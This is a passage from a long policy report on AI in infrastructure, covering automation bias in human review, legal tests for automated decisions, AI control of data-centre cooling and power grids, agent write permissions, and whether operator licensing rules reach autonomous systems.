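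Older medical studies found larger effects. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. These figures show how far experts can be misled more than how often they are, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

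*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accurate AI raised it by only 2.9 to 4.4 points, according to Stein. When the biased AI came with explanations, it still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials on an identification task, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which is known to protect against automation bias.

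Most participants in this research are also unlike grid control room staff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used lay people or paid online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Infrastructure professionals may therefore do better than Pharmer's students, though the radiologists were professionals too.

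Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, tracked people's gaze during a simulated drone inspection, with and without an AI that was 80 per cent accurate. Their experiment concerns where people look more than how often they defer to the AI. They identified the scanning patterns associated with missed information in each condition. A bridge owner that adds AI may therefore need to change how its inspectors search, rather than assume that their old routine will catch the AI's mistakes.

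### Green's objection to human oversight

If people often check badly, a rule requiring them to check may do little and could do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

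Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can satisfy the first with a token human reviewer. Giving people discretion to override algorithms doesn't solve the problem either, because they often reject the wrong recommendations. American judges, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. The documents that call for meaningful input never define it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but Green finds that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

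Green's more serious charge is that such rules legitimise bad systems. Officials who would hesitate to buy a flawed algorithm buy one anyway because a person will review its output. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed, despite having neither chosen the system nor had the power to fix it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

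Courts can make the same mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify using it.

The argument also applies to infrastructure, though some operators there can quickly learn that a decision was wrong. Green's examples are judges, police and welfare officials, who may never find out whether a decision was right. A grid operator who accepts a bad plan may see a line overload within the hour and learn to distrust the tool. That feedback helps with frequent, visible errors, but not with the turbine-maintenance tool that the nuclear regulators describe, because the damage from a skipped job could take years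 to appear, and engineers would have approved many of the tool's lists by then.

Green would replace this kind of oversight with a check on the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the algorithm.

### Friction, training and deciding first

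The best reply to Green is that most of these failures come from poor checking arrangements, and that better ones exist. Green accepts that oversight could improve, and says that how much it could improve is an open empirical question.

Reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's. In experiments, this reduced over-reliance, probably because people then had an answer to compare with the machine's. Stein recommends it for nuclear safety review, but only for AI findings that bear directly on safety, because it means doing much of the work twice.

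In Beck and colleagues' task, participants could accept the AI's figure with one click, but some had to do extra work to reject it. A designer could instead ask every reviewer to enter the figure from the source table and have the software compare it with the AI's. Accepting and rejecting would then take the same effort.

Software can also split a question into smaller parts for people to answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items that an AI had answered with low confidence, including 76 it had got wrong. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people more accurate on the items it had got right but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong. This gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

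Another option is for the AI not to recommend a single action. GridOptions, the control-room tool for high-voltage lines, offers several plans, partly because operators can only accept or refuse a single recommendation, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain. In an experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, some players received only a signal that a decision deserved attention. Experts got over 70 per cent of the benefit of being told what to do. Novices gained less, so the method suits an experienced control-room team better than new recruits.

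Pilots who train with automation that breaks down do better than pilots who only hear that it might, according to Stein, although the bias doesn't disappear. Intending to resist false alerts isn't enough either, since pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine because of a false alert after saying they never would.

People also need to keep the skills they use for checking. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, reports that endoscopists found fewer abnormalities after losing access to an AI tool they had been using. Bye has a similar worry about reactor operators, and asks whether people who have only ever monitored a plant could step in to run it. Stein would have reviewers do some assessments without AI, and would plant errors in its output to see how many they catch. Bye also suggests what he calls a wild idea, a system that randomly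 mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert.

In the experiments Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable for their judgements made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure did not protect them in the same way. This lends some support to the engineer's seal, provided the engineer sees it as a personal judgement rather than the last form to fill in.

These measures weaken Green's claim that oversight can't work, but they take time and money, and a rule that only requires "human review" lets an organisation skip them. A utility could produce the sort of evidence Green wants by planting errors and publishing the share its staff caught. Without such evidence, having a reviewer is a poor reason to trust the system.

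### Where the law draws the line

European data protection law treats advising and deciding differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises.

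If "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. But Green quotes guidance from Britain's data protection regulator that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since adopted a similar rule, treating a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it.

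The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan.

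The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, since SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that hires tunnellers from a recruitment company's automated ranking. If the contractor almost always rejects applicants below a certain rank, the ranking may be the decision, even though a manager signs every rejection letter.

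However, Article 22 protects individuals, and most infrastructure decisions are not about a particular person. A tunnel's cost forecast or a plan to reroute power around a damaged line affects many people but isn't about any one of them, so the SCHUFA test is useful in these cases only as an analogy.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to US federal agencies in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. The areas it lists include critical infrastructure, and AI that performs safety-critical functions in dams, power grids or traffic control is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. The memorandum covers only the federal government's own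 use of AI, so it would apply to a federal dam but not to a private utility.

"Principal basis" is a better test than "solely" because an agency can't escape it by adding a reviewer. If engineers at a federal dam nearly always follow an AI's advice on when to open the gates, the advice is probably the principal basis for opening them, and the agency has to meet the extra requirements even though an engineer gives the order. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much influence makes a basis "principal", just as the Court of Justice set no figure for "draws strongly".

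An agreement rate alone can't show whether a person is still deciding. Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, but a reviewer who accepts 98 per cent of recommendations could be careless, or could be careful and have a tool that is right 98 per cent of the time. Testing the reviewer with deliberately wrong recommendations would distinguish the two cases. If the reviewer accepts nearly all of those too, the AI is making the decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias but doesn't set a rate at which reviewers must detect errors.

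### Six hundred recommendations in a shift

A reviewer with the right skills and attitude still needs enough time. Suppose a system issues 600 recommendations for rerouting a city's trains in an eight-hour shift, or one every 48 seconds. If a proper check takes four minutes, a reviewer who never takes a break can check 120 of them, or 20 per cent. Checking them all would take five such reviewers.

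The table shows how the numbers change with the time per check. The ten-minute figure is an assumption about how long a check might take if reviewers formed their own view first.

| Time per check | Checks per reviewer in a shift | Share of the 600 | Reviewers needed to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds | 600 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 120 | 20% | 5 |
| 10 minutes, own view first | 48 | 8% | 13 |

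A company that assigns one person to approve every recommendation has in effect chosen the first row. It would record 600 human decisions, but the person would have had only a fifth of the time that a proper check takes for each one. Using the best-supported safeguard for every recommendation takes 13 people, which may cost more than the system saves.

One reviewer spending four minutes on each check leaves 480 recommendations unreviewed. If these lapse unless someone approves them, the system is decision support in every case, although managers will be tempted to change the setting when trains start to run late. If they take effect unless someone objects, the system acts without a person deciding in four cases out of five, and in those cases it is autonomous AI, even if the supplier sells it as an adviser.

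Checking a random sample doesn't change this. If a reviewer checks 120 of the 600 recommendations, nobody has a say in the other 480 actions. If 12 of the 600 are wrong, the reviewer will see two or three of them on average, and the rest will go through. A clean sample doesn't prove much about the whole shift either, since even with 13 wrong recommendations there is about a one-in-twenty chance that none is among the 120. Sampling is still worth doing because it can show whether the system works well enough to keep.

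Five reviewers would see all 12 errors but might not recognise them as errors. They would miss about eight if they did no better than Beck and colleagues' participants with errors that required knowledge of the rules.

It would make more sense for one reviewer to check the 120 recommendations that could do the most harm, such as those that send a train towards a track where people are working. The operating company should write the rule that selects them. If the AI selects them instead, the reviewer won't see the recommendations whose danger the AI underestimates, and will have no reason to look for them.

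Samsami demands that companies state how much their reviewers can check. That figure also shows how much of a system's output can honestly count as advice. If a rail operator can pay for only one reviewer, it can describe at most 120 of the 600 recommendations as decision support, and it should have to justify the other 480 as the actions of a machine.

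## Where in infrastructure does AI already act on its own?

By 2022, trained software had been controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres for about four years. At first the software only produced recommendations, which operators carried out themselves, so the programme shows the whole change from advice to action. Also in 2022, Hintze and Dunn described AI running a power grid, but they called the technical details speculative. Cases other than Google's need more care, because announcements about AI in infrastructure often don't make clear whether a system is in ordinary service, being piloted or only planned.

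### From advice to control at Google

A data centre houses thousands of servers, and the largest centres now cost billions of dollars. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the servers' heat. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that it had trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to recommend better settings for this equipment. One group of networks predicted the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent.

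Operators at Google's data centres at first vetted each of the AI's cooling recommendations and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google removed the human decision because of this workload, not because it had found that operators chose badly.

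The system that followed reads the sensors every five minutes. Neural networks in the cloud predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards combinations that have low-confidence predictions or break the safety limits, then sends the data centre the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system checks those settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

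Operators still set the limits and supervise the system. They can switch the AI off at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state.

At launch, direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 per cent over its historical level, and after nine months the improvement was about 30 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the 40 per cent from the advisory stage, which came from tests with the recommendations switched on and off, because the 30 per cent is a twelve-month average. Google had also confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The figures show that direct control can save a good deal of energy without people having to carry out the AI's advice, but not that it saves more than people following the same advice would.

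The AI also found methods that surprised the operators. In winter, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Unforeseen behaviour of this kind worries Hintze and Dunn, but here it was harmless, and the safety limits applied whether or not anyone had anticipated it.

These results are now eight years old. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but that figure also depends on building design and equipment, so it doesn't measure what AI control contributes.

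### Cooling in other buildings

DeepMind and Google next tried a similar system on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The AI controlled the plant that chills water for cooling, using 50 measurements to choose 12 settings every five minutes.

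The software first drew 100,000 combinations of settings from the permitted range. For each one, neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. Because the engineers had trained several networks, they could use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity with an upper limit, the software kept a combination only if:

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

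α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7°C and α is 1. A combination with a predicted peak of 6.5°C and an uncertainty of 0.3°C passes, because the total is 6.8°C. One with a predicted peak of 6.6°C and an uncertainty of 0.6°C fails at 7.2°C, even though the prediction is within the limit. The software normally chose the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty.

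This filter works only if the predictions are good. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits, but small violations were acceptable. The building's management system ran further safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

The engineers retrained the model every day on the latest data, so a system that a regulator tested on Monday would have changed slightly by Friday. This differs from the usual practice, described by Hintze and Dunn, of finishing training before deployment. To collect new data, the software sometimes favoured settings whose effects were uncertain, though it chose only from those that had passed the filter. A regulator might accept such experiments in an office but want tighter limits in a complex with a clinic.

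To measure the savings, the engineers alternated days between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller, so that both ran in similar weather. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these tests as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's own system as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source confirms it, though Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's. The label makes little difference to a regulator, because trained networks choose the equipment's settings in both cases.

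Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, uses a machine-learning model to control temperature and humidity at several sites. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes the system as completely automated. A gateway blocks any setting that would take the site outside safe operating conditions, and the model learns from each rejection. Equinix reports that the system cut energy use in Frankfurt by 900 megawatt-hours a year, or about 100 kilowatts on average, and improved PUE by 10 per cent at a site in Singapore. Benitez describes no comparison like Trane's alternating days, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the AI. Equinix, like Google, automated partly because of workload, as its technicians no longer had time to read dashboards.

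Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has used AI to optimise airflow since 2021. In one pilot region, this cut supply fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Jim Gao, who led efficiency work at Google, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to bring such AI to other industrial sites. Phaidra cites an energy reduction of up to 40 per cent as proof that AI could safely optimise physical infrastructure, but that figure comes from Google's advisory stage, when operators still carried out the recommendations.

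*LC-Opt* (2025) describes a slower route to deployment for liquid cooling. After simulation, its developers plan to test their controller on a small physical rig. They would then run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it would calculate settings without applying them and operators would compare these with the existing controller's settings. The AI would control part of the cooling only after these tests, under supervision and away from critical equipment.

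### Electricity grids

Power grids were highly automated long before machine learning. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grids already have telemetry, alarms and protection logic, and must stay within strict limits on voltage and power flow. Much of what acts on a grid without approval is this conventional automation, including the batteries that follow NESO's fixed curve.

The clearest case of AI acting on a national grid is in Switzerland. When generation or consumption departs from the schedule, the grid operator Swissgrid has to restore the balance with control energy, which is extra or reduced output. To do this well, it must predict the imbalance early and choose the most favourable market in which to correct it. Swissgrid (2026) explains that its specialists had the data for this but often lacked the time to analyse it. It reports that AI now deploys the control energy completely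 automatically, while the operator keeps an overview of the grid.

This resembles Level 3 on the NRC's scale, with a human supervising. A bad prediction could lead Swissgrid to buy too much energy or buy it in an expensive market. It would be less likely to cause a blackout on its own, because faster automatic reserves across continental Europe respond to any remaining imbalance.

In Japan, Chubu Electric Power Grid has used AI for voltage control since 16 May 2023. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (Fukuzawa, 2026) describes how it works. Engineers take a year of grid data, calculate the best settings for equipment such as transformers, and train models to reproduce them. The models then produce settings from live data. Because the training targets came from a conventional calculation, engineers can repeat that calculation afterwards to see how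 far the AI's settings were from the best ones.

It is less clear whether Chubu's AI acts or advises. Fukuzawa calls the live stage "on-line control", but also writes that operators achieve optimal voltage control with the AI's help. The answer depends on whether operators confirm each setting before it reaches the equipment.

Other grid projects are at an earlier stage or deliberately avoid control:

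- **Voltage control in the laboratory.** Sandia Lab News describes a team that connected AI controls to commercial inverters, which link solar panels and batteries to the grid. It did so before any field deployment, because simulations can miss communication problems that appear with real equipment.
- **Outage management in California.** The state's grid operator began piloting generative AI for this work in 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025).
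- **Analysis in German control rooms.** GridCompanion, an assistant that the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, helps staff with analysis but doesn't intervene in the grid, as VDE (2026) reports.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes allowing full automation for jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, but requiring human approval before a utility restores service after a failure. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits for any AI.

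This is a sensible guide to risk, but it doesn't quite describe where AI acts now. Fixed automation already does many of the fastest jobs. Google's AI works more slowly, choosing targets every few minutes for conventional controllers to meet. Chubu's models also produce settings for conventional equipment. This limits the damage from a bad choice, because the conventional layer can reject it or respond to its effects.

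People still do some grid work because no automated system does all of it. *A-CPES* (2026) lists tasks such as deciding which problem to solve next, working out why a calculation has no feasible solution, and turning a solution into safely sequenced switching orders. It proposes that AI agents take over this entire loop of tasks, but the operators it describes are still preparing to deploy them.

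### Trains and traffic signals

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, mostly without machine learning. On a line such as Line 14 in Paris, which opened in 1998, signalling software works out how far each train may travel, and an onboard computer keeps the speed low enough to stop within that distance. Engineers can calculate in advance where such a train will stop. When Paris converted Line 1 to driverless running, the minimum gap between trains fell from 105 to 85 seconds. Staff in a control room deal with faults and emergencies.

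Freight railways can work this way too. Rio Tinto, the mining company, runs driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia that controllers monitor from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trains no longer have to stop to change drivers. By contrast, Deutsche Bahn introduced AI on suburban lines around Stuttgart to suggest to dispatchers which train should go first when services run late. The most autonomous trains may therefore involve less AI than a railway where dispatchers still make the decisions.

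Traffic lights have a similar history. SCOOT, a British system from the 1970s and 1980s, measures traffic as it approaches a junction. A few seconds before the lights are due to change, it decides whether to change them up to four seconds early or late. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, predicts when vehicles will arrive and computes a new schedule for the lights. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, it cut travel times by about a quarter. Surtrac is AI in the older sense of automated planning, and its choices don't come from training.

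Alibaba's City Brain took control of the traffic signals at 104 junctions in a district of Hangzhou, and traffic there reportedly sped up by 15 per cent in the first year. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of City Brain's control from other changes in traffic.

Google's Green Light uses AI to propose better traffic signal timings, but city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google estimates the emissions savings from the modelled fuel consumption of a reference vehicle, adjusted for each region, rather than by measuring exhaust emissions.

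Some new roads still make little use of AI. One is the D4, a 48-kilometre tolled highway in the Czech Republic that opened in 2024. In *Vinci reflects on AI use in the Czech Republic's first highway PPP* (Quirke, 2026), Daniela Pedret of the operating company says AI isn't yet widely integrated into the core systems, though tests have recently begun. The highway has a 28-year maintenance contract, so the operator could add an AI system long after the public approved the project. Driverless cars may also start using the road without the operator installing anything.

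### Machines on construction sites

Hintze and Dunn expect AI in design and construction mostly to advise. Saurabh Mishra's opinion article in Engineering News-Record, *AI in Construction*, gives one reason to think they are right about the most consequential work. Mishra accepts that building sites are being automated, but argues that planning and design determine most of a project's cost, risk and timetable before crews arrive, and that AI will have a larger economic effect there than on site.

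Some construction machines already act on their own. Gamuda, a Malaysian contractor, developed software for tunnel boring machines on a metro line in Kuala Lumpur and later used it on Sydney Metro West. The software steers the machine and runs several of its other functions, while a human operator remains in control and can take over. It makes many small corrections along a route that engineers have already fixed. The government of New South Wales forecast that it would steer more accurately.

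At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to carry, spread and compact material. A few people in a control room assign work to more than a dozen machines and monitor them, but nobody approves each pass of a roller. Much of this automation follows set instructions, so the case is better evidence that construction machines can work without drivers than that learned AI is building dams.

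In 2022, newspapers reported that AI and unmanned machines would build the Yangqu Dam in western China layer by layer, like a giant 3D print. The reports described a plan by researchers, so they don't show how much of the work machines did unaided.

Earthmoving is also becoming more autonomous. In late 2025, the American start-up Bedrock Robotics and the contractor Sundt reported that excavators running Bedrock's software had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth (about 50,000 cubic metres) on a large factory site. People drove the trucks that the excavators loaded, and supervised the excavators more closely than Google's operators supervise their cooling system.

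Site robots can move autonomously and still only advise on the project. *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company has tested a four-legged robot on several British sites and plans to deploy more. The robots take photographs, scan the building and help check it against the design model. If a scan shows a pipe in the wrong place, a person decides whether to move it. The robot needs safety rules for its movement because it could knock someone over, but its scans raise the same questions as any other inspection evidence.

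### Permission to read and permission to write

AI can also act on a project by changing its records. An AI agent normally reaches other software through an account, whose permissions determine which records the agent can open and which it can change. Samsami argues that an agent stops being advisory once it has permission to write to a project's document system or asset register. In Samsami's view, what the agent can write matters more for governance than how intelligent it is, because that access determines how far an error can spread.

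A bridge owner that uses an agent to review inspection reports could give the same model any of the permissions in the table.

| Permission | What the agent can do | When a person decides | What an error can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Suggest that a worn bearing needs replacing | Before anyone changes a record | The person who reads the suggestion |
| Write drafts | Prepare a work order and place it in a queue | When approving the draft | The reviewer, and the work if the reviewer misses the error |
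| Write to the asset register | Change the bearing's condition from "poor" to "good" | Possibly never | Every schedule, budget and program that uses the rating |
| Send orders | Order parts or cancel an inspection | After the order has gone out, if at all | Suppliers, work crews and the bridge itself |

The third row is the easiest to overlook because changing a word in a database looks like paperwork. But if scheduling software automatically postpones work on bearings in good condition, it cancels a repair without anyone deciding to. Similarly, an agent that drafts a reply to a contractor's quotation is giving advice, but if it also has permission to send the reply, it may change the price of the job.

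Samsami's test needs a small qualification. A written note has no effect on its own if a person must read and approve it first, as in the second row. And an agent with read-only access can still cause an action if another program carries out its recommendations. A regulator therefore has to trace the output to the person who decides or the machine that acts, rather than check one account's permissions.

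This is harder when several agents work together. In the bridge programme that Samsami imagines, one agent's output becomes another's input at two points. A cost-forecasting agent could rely on a wrong condition rating without checking it. Even if each agent had a competent owner, there might be nobody who could see the error pass between them.

Most of the evidence on agents in infrastructure still concerns pilots and early versions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software that lets agents run grid simulations for the companies that operate high-voltage lines. Its requirements include role-based access rights, a traceable record of the work and human oversight. An agent that can write only to a simulator can't open a circuit breaker, though it can still get a study wrong. Benitez hopes that agents at Equinix will eventually deal directly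 with suppliers' agents, but says very few companies are using agents to optimise physical systems.

Utilities may also struggle to work out afterwards what an agent did. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that they already use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand. But one expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. This makes advice harder to check even when the system has read-only access, and if it can also change records, the utility might not know which ones to restore.

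### Repetition and phase

Hintze and Dunn's distinction between phases still holds for the largest decisions. AI doesn't choose where a railway goes or whether to build a dam, and the best-documented learned systems that act without approval run assets already in use. But both phases have exceptions. Gamuda's software steers tunnelling machines during construction, while Green Light and GridCompanion only advise on roads and grids that have operated for decades.

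Their reason for drawing the line, that AI suits decisions that recur often and provide plenty of feedback, has held up better than the line itself. A tunnel boring machine needs constant steering corrections, and its sensors soon show whether each one worked. Restoring power after a major failure is a use-phase decision, but AI is poorly suited to it because such failures are rare and each one is different.

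AI agents with write access weaken even this version of the rule. It was hard to train an AI to take rare decisions, but a language model can draft a cancellation for a once-a-decade inspection without having practised on thousands of similar cases, and the bridge owner can authorise it to send the cancellation by changing one account setting.

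## Do rules written for people reach AI that acts on its own?

If an AI agent cancels a routine inspection of an American highway bridge, the federal rule requiring a qualified team leader at the bridge does not apply, because it governs only inspections that take place. But the same regulations set a maximum interval between routine inspections, normally 24 months. A state that exceeds this interval is in breach, whether a person or a program cancelled the inspection.

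Hintze and Dunn's claim that existing rules don't cover AI that acts is most plausible for rules like the one about team leaders. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Many rules control an action by requiring something of a qualified person, such as a licence, an examination or a signature.
2. When autonomous AI acts, no person takes that decision.
3. No other rule does the same work.
4. The action therefore escapes control.

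Step 1 is true. For example, an engineer must be in responsible charge of a sealed design. Step 2 is true of each action, although people still choose to install the system, set its operating limits and leave it running. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, and settling it requires looking at particular rules.

### Reactor and grid operators

The licence conditions for existing American reactors, in section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, include a clear example of a rule written for people. Only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the chain reaction or the power level. Anyone using other equipment that could affect either needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. To get a licence, operators must pass a written examination, an operating test and a medical examination, and they must keep requalifying.

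This rule mostly keeps AI out rather than letting it escape control. A utility might want a trained model to raise and lower a reactor's output as demand on the grid changes. According to the law firm K&L Gates, this is load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, and section 50.54 doesn't currently allow it. Reactor protection systems can shut a plant down without an operator's consent, but the regulations provide for them separately. If a rule reserves an action for a person and makes no exception, a company that gives the action to a machine breaks the rule, so step 4 doesn't follow.

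Regulators face a harder problem when they want to allow automation and must decide what replaces the person. Part 53 of the same regulations is an optional licensing framework for new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It permits load following if either a licensed person or an automatic system can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. For other equipment, the text on eCFR does not require an operator's consent, only that a licensed person be monitoring the plant's condition at the time.

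Part 53 goes further for plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action in an accident. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the NRC licenses individually. The rules require less of operators when the design depends less on them, and the burden of proof shifts from examining the operator to analyzing the reactor.

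The NRC's proposed Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would let applicants design reactors for what the NRC calls off-site or autonomous operation. It could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet, as Power Magazine reports, though the draft keeps separate licensing rules for "operator-dependent facilities". Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under a recent executive order. If one operator oversees ten reactors, the operator's licence will be weak evidence that any particular action at one of them was sound.

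Rules for grid operators work differently. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for high-voltage grids, and one requires companies to staff real-time control positions with NERC-certified people, but it doesn't require a certified person to take each action. For decades, software has automatically sent instructions to generators every few seconds while certified staff watched, so a trained model could do the same without breaching this standard.

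But NERC also regulates results. The company that balances supply and demand in an area may not let its imbalance stay beyond a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The company breaks the standard even if an AI system causes the imbalance, so step 3 of the argument is false.

One protection does disappear when an AI system sends a command straight to a substation's computer. NERC defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel. When an operator gives one by telephone, the recipient has to repeat it back, and the operator has to confirm it. This rule mainly guards against mishearing, which isn't a risk between computers. But repeating a command aloud also gives a second person the chance to notice that it makes no sense, and nobody gets that chance with the AI's command.

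### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The law gives some powers over infrastructure, such as granting permits or closing roads, only to public officials. If software exercises one of these powers, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a tax debt of about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. Joseph Pintarich's accountant had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the tax office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid by the deadline. The tax office then told him that it had never decided to waive the rest, about A$318,000.

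All three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them still found for the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to go through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and then express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

Justice Kerr dissented because "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made". He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter sent in its name by showing that its officer had meant something else. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies already relied so much on automation. The High Court refused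 to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) wrote that the case raised the question of whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

Suppose a road authority lets an AI system issue permits for heavy lorries to cross an old bridge. On the majority's reasoning, a permit that no official had considered might not be a decision, and a haulage company that relied on it might have had no permission to cross. A company that was refused a permit might also struggle to challenge the refusal, because a court could find that there was no decision to review. Leaving permits to software would then protect the authority and disadvantage both companies.

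The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. The case was about an officer who produced a letter he didn't intend, which is quite different from a system designed to decide by itself. Parliament can also close the gap by statute. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 already lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own. Such a provision settles whether the program's output is lawful, but it doesn't show that the program decides well.

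*Pintarich* also has a narrow reach in infrastructure, because most daily operations don't require a statutory decision. When public or private operators stop a pump or close a metro door, they usually act as owners of equipment rather than under a power that the law reserves for officials.

### The NRC's search for gaps

The fullest attempt to count the rules that depend on people comes from the nuclear industry. In June 2023 the NRC commissioned a review of its regulations and guidance from the Southwest Research Institute, which it published in October 2024. According to the NRC's summary, the review examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. The summary mostly refers to AI as "super intelligence", the agency's new term for it.

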